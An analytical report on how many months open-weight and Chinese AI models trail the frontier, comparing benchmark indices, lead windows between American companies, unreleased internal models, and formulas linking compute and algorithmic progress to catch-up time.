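Open-weight models small enough to run on a home computer are further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's latest figure is from August 2025, when a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, according to the copy of its article on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI counted models of up to 40 billion parameters as fitting on the newest card, and Ergo is more than 27 times that size. Epoch AI cautioned that the lag in real use may be longer, because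 developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The figure is now more than a year old, and the frontier has moved a long way since.

### Whether companies will keep publishing

All these lags depend on companies choosing to publish their models' weights, and in 2026 some showed signs of reluctance. Besides Anthropic's observation that Chinese laboratories were holding back their best models, Epoch AI's spring data listed Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own services, though both companies had published the weights of earlier leading models. In August, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, citing the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

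Mozilla, however, noted that a major American laboratory had returned to publishing weights and that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. Mistral and Amazon then released their large models in the autumn.

The companies' reluctance had not clearly lengthened the lag by the spring, since the closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on the ECI, below the open Kimi K2.6. But only a few developers publish models near the frontier, so one company's decision can change the lag substantially. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro private, the lag in Raschka's comparison could have been as long as Ergo's 177 days instead of 93.

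## How far Chinese developers trail American ones

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the ECI was American. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14. It measured the lag on each day, as in its later estimate for open-weight models, but treated scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the series ended, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag had grown to more than eight months.

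The seven-month lag is twice the 3.5-month average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models over much the same period, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. The figures differ partly because the open-weight group also includes American models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI also used a different method for each figure.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

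The most fully documented estimate for a single model comes from CAISI, a US government body. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and estimated that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months (CAISI, 2026). The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models solved on CAISI's nine benchmarks.

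| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
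| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

CAISI wrote PortBench and built CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult hacking challenges on a university's training platform. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps this set "semi-private", meaning a few outside parties may have seen it.

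CAISI combined the results using a simpler version of the ECI's formula, without separate slopes and applied to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The five fields have equal weight, as do the benchmarks within each field. CAISI reports capability on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

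On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. But DeepSeek's own technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The disagreement is therefore between a lag of three to six months and one of eight months.

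### Objections to the eight-month figure

CAISI belongs to a government that regards China as a rival, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* noted that two of the widest gaps were on CAISI's own tests. The commenter preferred the explanation that DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks, but also gave a less charitable one, that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run. The commenter would not be surprised if a Chinese government evaluation found the opposite.

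The weighting strengthens this objection. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cybersecurity test of the nine and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench counts for a tenth. If CAISI's weights applied to the nine tests alone, these three, which have by far the widest gaps, would make up half the result. V4 Pro's cybersecurity score is also an estimate based on only some of the challenges.

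In CAISI's favour, it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup less likely. It also published results favourable to DeepSeek, which showed that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

Outsiders still can't check PortBench, but CAISI's result is close to the results of demanding or private tests written outside the government. V4 Pro was 33 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2. A commenter under *How far behind are open models?* noted that METR had found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, could complete tasks of about the same length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

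The lag on the Artificial Analysis index is much shorter. V4 Pro scored 52 on the index and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* calculates that V4 Pro had matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 2.2 months.

### How a 2.7% gap can be seven months

Two weeks before CAISI published its result, Stanford University's annual AI Index gave a very different impression. China appeared to have "nearly erased" the American lead, according to the summary quoted in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena.

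Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess, so a difference of *d* points predicts how often voters will prefer the higher-rated model:

expected share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 39-point lead on Arena, the higher-rated model is expected to win about 56% of votes against the other. The 2.7% figure has no comparable meaning, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the percentage lead to about 1.6% without changing any predicted votes.

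Converting a lead in points into months requires the speed of progress. Rogelberg reports that GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points in May 2023, and Opus 4.6's lead of 39 points, or 2.7%, implies a rating of about 1,480. So the top rating rose by at most about 180 points in 34 months, or about five points a month. At that rate, gaining 39 points takes seven to eight months. This estimate is rough because progress was probably uneven, but it shows that the AI Index and CAISI could both be right about the same models.

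Voters also judge answers to whatever questions people bring to the site. Two models may answer those questions almost equally well but differ greatly on a task that would take an expert 20 hours.

### Kimi K3

Claims about China's progress became much stronger after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a headline based on Arena rankings. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the gap could shrink to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). The lag depended heavily on the test. Most of the figures below come from scaling01, and the lags in the first, second and last rows are calculated from the models' release dates.

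| Test | Kimi K3's result | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, website coding | First place | None |
| Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks | Beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 | One to seven weeks |
| Artificial Analysis index | Third place | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI (unofficial calculation) | 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than seven months |

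Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks favoured K3's strengths. Of these, 24 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Even so, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12, and Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* quotes the announcement and adds that Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, which typically uses far more computation than similar tests of its American rivals.

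The British and American institutes jointly tested K3's hacking skills in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On the simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Another test used 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 did not exploit any of them to run its own code, while the best models did so with 20 on average. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

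Specialists who looked beyond the rankings estimated a longer gap than the headlines did. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, with six as his best guess. He also cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated about eight months from the quality of K3's pre-training. Four to six months seems the most reasonable range, because the ECI covers more kinds of ability than Arena or Moonshot's list.

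All of these are calendar lags. scaling01 also estimated a lead window, based on when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. It projected that the Chinese trend would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. K3 dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

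### Estimates from autumn 2026

After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the financial research service Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (Cheng, 2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that the service had put it at 9% in May and 6% in June. Like Arena's 2.7%, these percentages can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but not how many months it amounts to. Cheng also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the lag at two to three months.

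That is close to the 93 days in Raschka's December comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on October 23. Reports of its score on the Artificial Analysis index conflict. *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) gave 55 points, three behind Claude Opus 5.5. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes) gave 46 or 47 points, 11 to 12 behind the leaders. New American releases could explain the wider gap but not the lower score. Neither report is a first-hand source, so the 93 days are better evidence.

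For GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, the available estimate covers only cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind.

By late November, some reports predicted that the lag would grow. The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a figure of up to nine months and cited export controls among the causes. EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, might slip from November into 2027. If Chinese laboratories release nothing stronger in the meantime, their measured lag will keep growing.

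### Whether the lag is shrinking

The gap has narrowed when measured with the same set of tests over time. On the ECI, Chinese models were more than eight months behind at the end of 2025, about five months behind when Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, and four to five months behind with K3 in July. CAISI's estimate fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 in June. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, while the leading Chinese models of spring and summer 2026 were one to three and a half months behind.

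All three therefore show a shorter lag by the summer of 2026, but part of the fall on the ECI is due to when the lag was measured. The April and July figures are from release days, when the lag is shortest, while the figure for the end of 2025 is not.

The Decoder pointed out that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap while Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. But CAISI's chart measures the gap in points, which can widen while the lag in months stays the same, as in the earlier example of a follower repeating the leader's path. In its text, CAISI describes an American lead of roughly eight months.

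Forecasts of the gap differ even more than measurements of it. Extending the trends from July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 suspects that Chinese laboratories have trained specifically for such visible tests. If so, the ECI forecast is the better guide to general ability, although a single unexpectedly strong Chinese model could overturn it.

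## The gap between leading companies, and the models they keep inside

When an American company leads, its nearest rival is usually another American company. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150.0 on the ECI. The table shows how long each rival took to release a model that scored at least as high, based on Epoch AI's spring 2026 scores.

| Rival | First model to match GPT-5 | Release date | Lead window |
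|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | November 18, 2025 | 103 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) | February 5, 2026 | 182 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark (155.1) | April 8, 2026 | 244 days |
| Moonshot and Alibaba | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) and Qwen 3.6 Max Preview (150.2) | April 20, 2026 | 256 days |

The Chinese companies took two and a half times as long as Google to reach GPT-5's score. But Meta reached it only 12 days before them, so an American company is not always a close rival. Anthropic's time would fall to 109 days if a near-tie counted, because Claude Opus 4.5 missed GPT-5's score by a tenth of a point in November. The contrast is sharper for Gemini 3 Pro, which OpenAI passed after 23 days, while Kimi K3 took about eight months by scaling01's unofficial calculation.

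### How long a company stays first

The same data show which company had the highest-scoring released model on each date, starting with OpenAI's o3.

| Company in first place | Model that took first place | From | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | 84 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 103 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
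| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 70 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | At least 84 (still first in late May) |

The six completed periods averaged 54 days. OpenAI led most of the time, and whenever it lost the lead, it regained it within a month.

Some of these changes were decided by very small margins. Grok 4 beat o3 by 0.16 points, while the credible intervals for most of these models are about ten points wide. If xAI had not led for a month, OpenAI would have held the lead for seven months in 2025, and the average lead would rise to 81 days. A public lead over the other American companies has therefore typically lasted two to three months.

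A company can also stay first without a long lead window. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days, but OpenAI kept first place because GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released the same day, scored 0.6 points higher than Opus 4.6.

In late May 2026, OpenAI's best released model scored 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, Google was a little over two months behind OpenAI, and Moonshot was six to seven months behind. By December, the order of the top two depended on the test. In Amazon's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on private coding tasks and worse on science.

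### Models that only employees can use

Those comparisons all use released models, so they miss any lead a company has in models it hasn't released. Companies rarely say when they finished training a model, so the best evidence is usually the earliest date on which someone is known to have used or announced it.

| Model | Earliest documented date | Later public date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
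| OpenAI's o3 | Announced December 20, 2024 | Released April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | In internal use February 24, 2026 | Announced April 7, 2026 | 42 days |
| Anthropic's biology research model | At work by about August 20, 2026 | Results published September 17, 2026, model still internal | At least 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's model for the Navier–Stokes problem | At work September 1, 2026 | Result announced September 8, 2026, model still internal | At least 7 days |
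| Anthropic's model for the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Found its algorithm October 16, 2026 | Result announced October 26, 2026, model still internal | At least 10 days |

The last three intervals are minimums, because the companies had still not released the models when they published the results. The first two may also be too short, since each company must have had some version of the model before the date shown.

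The biology model gives a rough idea of how much better an internal model can be. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 made seven open-source biology programs run up to 2.5 times faster. The internal model then made more than 30 such programs run about four times faster on average, in just under four weeks. Some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the task, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two models.

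A delay before release makes the measured lag too short if the leader holds its model back for longer than the follower does, and too long if the follower holds back for longer:

true lead window = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a rival releases a matching model 60 days after the leader does. If both companies had kept their models inside for the same length of time, the true window was also 60 days. If the leader had kept its model inside for 42 days and the rival released its own at once, the true window was 102 days. If the leader had waited 42 days and the rival 117, the true window was minus 15 days, meaning that the rival finished first.

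Delays matter more in comparisons between American companies, because a delay of six weeks is nearly as long as the average stay in first place. Delays could lengthen or shorten an eight-month lag behind the leader, but would be much less likely to reverse the order. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the Chinese might well "have things privately that are really, really good". He offered no evidence of a particular model, but the published lags don't rule it out.

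Government action may lengthen the delays. In June 2026, Axios reported that the US Commerce Department had placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had responded by shutting off access for everyone. Axios suggested that the best American companies might become wary of showing their most capable models. If they do, outsiders will know less about who is ahead.

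### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a model that was ahead before the public knew about it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, dates the internal release of the first early version to February 24, 2026, less than three weeks after the release of Opus 4.6. Early signs in training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely.

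On that day, Google was first on the ECI among released models, OpenAI second and Anthropic third. But Opus 4.6 was only 1.4 points behind Google's model, and Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" beyond Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's staff were probably already using a better model than any released one. It is harder to say whether Anthropic was first overall, because Google and OpenAI may also have had unreleased models stronger than their public ones.

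Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and build working attacks on them without human help. Largely for this reason, Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. It announced the model on April 7 and offered it to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. The decision was voluntary, since Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it. A measure of the lag based only on generally available models would leave out Mythos Preview.

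The date OpenAI matched Mythos Preview is less certain. It may have done so with GPT-5.5, released on April 23, whose gains in hacking were ranked by AISI alongside those of Mythos Preview. If so, Anthropic's window was 16 days from the announcement, or 58 from the first internal use. But OpenAI had also kept GPT-5.5 inside for some time, and Epoch AI's data include scores for pre-release versions. If OpenAI's delay was also six weeks, the window between the companies' first internal uses of these models was again 16 days. In June, however, Axios still called Mythos the most dangerous model for cybersecurity and OpenAI only "close". By that standard, the window had already lasted more than three months from the first internal use. The evidence is consistent with a window of about two weeks to over three months, and most of the uncertainty is about what counts as a match.

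Open-weight models did not match Mythos Preview in AISI's July tests. Six to seven months before Epoch AI's mid-October estimate for cybersecurity is mid-March to mid-April, around the time Mythos was announced. The same interval before GLM-5.3's August launch is January or February, before Anthropic's staff had Mythos. Neither calculation shows that an open model had caught up.

According to Axios, the Japanese company Sakana AI said that its Fugu Ultra system could reach Mythos-level performance by switching between other companies' publicly available models. Even if the company is right, it would be unable to build that capability itself and would depend on American developers continuing to offer their models.

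Chinese models would match Mythos in March 2027 by scaling01's projection, more than a year after Mythos was first used internally. AISI's estimate that open-weight models usually lag by four to seven months would have implied a match between August and November 2026. The scaling01 projection is later partly because it is based on a general index, on which Mythos was well above the trend, and partly because it tracks Chinese models specifically. It also relies on released models, so an unreleased Chinese model could already be closer.

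Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview proves "beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of national and global strategic consequence. He has a commercial interest in that view, although the model's hacking results give it some support. The case also shows that a company can have a strategically important capability for six weeks before the public learns of it.

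Mythos is a weaker guide to how long a lead in transformative AI would last. It stood out most in one field, and Anthropic concluded that its unusually large gains did not come from AI speeding up the company's research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. A leader with transformative AI would have AI speeding up its research, and its rivals might too. When Anthropic announced Mythos, every competitor learned what was now possible, and a leader with transformative AI might stay silent for longer.

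### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, six months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported. Neither company had released the model it used.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition involves up to three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. The hypothesis was that any method must take exponential time, so that on large puzzles each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor greater than one. The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than *n*, so the average factor per variable shrinks towards one as the puzzle gets larger.

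According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on October 16 with no human input, producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Researchers then spent time improving the presentation with Claude. OpenAI also took time over publication. According to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study its three new discoveries, and the experts recommended a different release strategy for each.

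The shared announcement date is therefore weak evidence of which company was first. If OpenAI's model found its proof between October 16 and 26, Anthropic was ahead by ten days at most, but if it found the proof earlier, OpenAI was ahead.

Anthropic describes the two results as independent and concurrent. Another result from that autumn gives some reason for caution about such coincidences. In early September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company started work on September 1 after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and its agents had an answer about 88 hours later. Axios' *OpenAI's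 historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

A rumour like that can bring two results close together without any exchange of methods, because a company can learn from it which problem is worth trying. There is no sign that this happened with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But the speed of the Navier–Stokes proof shows that the date of a result may depend mainly on when someone asks the question. Either company's model might have been able to refute the hypothesis weeks before it did.

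The double refutation is still good evidence that neither company had a long private lead over the other in this kind of mathematics. Public release dates could not have shown this, since both models were internal. But two models that solve the same problem can differ a good deal in ability. Matching results also attract more attention than results that only one company has. In May, OpenAI reported that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, according to Anthropic, an unreleased Claude model found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann hypothesis, after 650 failed ideas and another day and a half with about 60 copies working together. Either result alone would have suggested that one company was ahead.

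Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check a finished proof. Two companies could be equally good at proofs even if one is far better at long research projects that have no such check.

The result also gave neither company any practical power. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main bound tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large. A ten-day lead on this theorem brought little beyond the credit, whereas a developer ten days ahead with transformative AI could use it immediately.

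## Why followers can catch up with less: spreading methods and falling training costs

The first developer to reach a capability usually pays more for it than the second. The leader has to fund experiments without knowing which, if any, will work. A follower at least knows that the result is possible. OpenAI started working on the Navier–Stokes problem because of a rumour that it could be solved.

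The follower saves again at each later step. It can avoid some dead ends because the leader's product and announcements give clues about which approach worked. It can get parts of the method from papers and open code, and people it hires from the leader bring know-how that nobody wrote down. This spread of methods and know-how from leader to followers is called *algorithmic diffusion*.

By the time the follower trains its own model, computation is also cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, while better algorithms reduced the number of calculations needed. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later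 the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

### From o1 to R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists an estimate that, on some benchmarks, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, on January 20, 2025, just over four months after o1-preview.

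OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave DeepSeek a research direction. OpenAI said that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that its scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. But OpenAI did not publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek had to work out the method for itself. According to its R1 paper, the company started with its existing V3 model and rewarded it mainly for final answers that a program could check. The model developed long chains of reasoning without any worked examples to imitate, but the reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a small set of examples and more rounds of training. It also tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through possible next steps, as game-playing programs do, but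 had little success with either. Publishing these results spared later followers from repeating the failed approaches.

DeepSeek took four months to release a similar model, but it closed the gap on SemiAnalysis' tests only with the updated R1 of May 2025. Epoch AI finds this speed less mysterious if AI software becomes several times more efficient each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation (training on another model's outputs). Nobody outside the company can separate the effects of better efficiency and distillation, so the episode is weak evidence of how far a follower can get on ideas alone.

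### How compute and progress set the lag

A simple formula shows how much time falling costs can save. Suppose the leader reaches a capability using an amount of compute *C*, and better methods then divide the compute needed for that capability by *r* every year. After *t* years, a developer needs only *C*/*r*^*t*. A follower with 1/*k* of the leader's compute can reach the capability once *r*^*t* equals *k*, so:

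lag in years = ln(*k*) / ln(*r*)

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of *r* = 3 each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by ln 10/ln 3 = 2.30/1.10 years, or about 25 months. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was 10 for all stages of training, which would cut the lag to one year.

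*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives a still higher figure. It distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracked how the least training compute needed to reach that score fell over time. The fitted rates of decline had a median of 16× per year and a weighted average of about 60×. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20×.

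| Estimate | *r* per year (80% range) | Lag with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 9 months (5 to 40) |

Catch-up progress is the right measure for estimating a lead window, but MIRI's rates are fragile. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the rates for individual scores ranged from just over 1-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, and far higher in one version of the analysis. The critic also suspected that newer models were better prepared for the benchmarks, and noted that reasoning models save on training partly by using more compute for each answer. Still, the critic agreed that 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up progress and made a forecast that implied a 13-fold reduction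 over the following year. A reasonable central range is therefore 10- to 20-fold a year, which gives a lag of 9 to 12 months in this example.

If both developers' compute also grows by a factor *g* each year, the lag becomes ln(*k*)/ln(*rg*). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. With *r* = 10 and *g* = 5, a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute is seven months behind. This is similar to the measured Chinese lags, but it does not confirm the formula, because other combinations of *k*, *r* and *g* give the same answer.

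### Why the leader can stay ahead anyway

Cheaper training helps the leader too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an *access effect*, in which a given level of performance costs less over time and so more developers can reach it, from a *performance effect*, in which a given budget buys a better model. For example, a new method may let a start-up match last year's best model while the leader uses the same method to build a better one.

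Rivals can therefore keep reaching capabilities the leader already has without ever overtaking the leader. The leader may even pull further ahead, because the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others. The company that discovers a better method also usually benefits from it before its rivals do.

The performance effect weakens when there is little left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader in that field can improve almost no further, while followers can still catch up. But Pilz and colleagues note that even a slight advantage can bring large gains when rivals compete directly. In automated share trading, for example, a slightly faster program can take the profit before its rivals act.

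### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

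Most of the other improvements they tested saved less than half the compute, and the saving did not depend much on scale. Extrapolating to the large models of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Most of that gain came from the Transformer and from a better balance between a model's size and its training data. For models trained with very little compute (10^16 calculations), the gain over about a decade might be only 20 times.

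A 20-fold gain over ten years gives an *r* of about 1.35. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of another's compute would be nearly eight years behind instead of one or two. A large company with a tenth of the leader's compute would get much more from new methods than a hobbyist would, so the formula is more reliable for rivals near the frontier.

Scale also affects how to interpret the measured *r*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one old invention can look like a steady flow of new ones, because its advantage over earlier methods grows as developers add compute. A follower whose compute stays the same does not get that part of the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them, so a follower could know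 the leader's method but lack the compute to benefit from it.

The 2024 study judged gains that depend on scale to be negligible, but it inferred this from the results of published models. The later experiments are more direct evidence, though their models were tiny. Epoch AI points out that the largest used around 10^18 calculations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of the recent progress. If so, hobbyists may be better off than the Transformer results suggest, since some of the best data is public. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared the text used for GPT-2 in 2019 with newer open collections, which are far larger and more carefully filtered.

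Evidence from full-sized models also suggests that compute matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025 and attributed 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Progress shared by all developers made training 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year. Over the same period, the top-scoring model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold.

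Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute major developers needed for a low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by a factor of 50. The study had to use rough outside estimates of the compute behind many closed models. It also excluded reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about catching up the way DeepSeek did with R1.

### Whether the gap eventually closes

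Even a developer that never raises its budget might end up with a model almost as good as the leader's. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, imagine one developer that always spends $1,000 on training and another that multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. They measure performance by *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

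loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here *C* is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. The loss never falls below 1.7, however large *C* becomes. The big spender gets close to that floor first and then has little left to gain, while the small spender keeps improving. With these numbers, the gap between them grows for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero.

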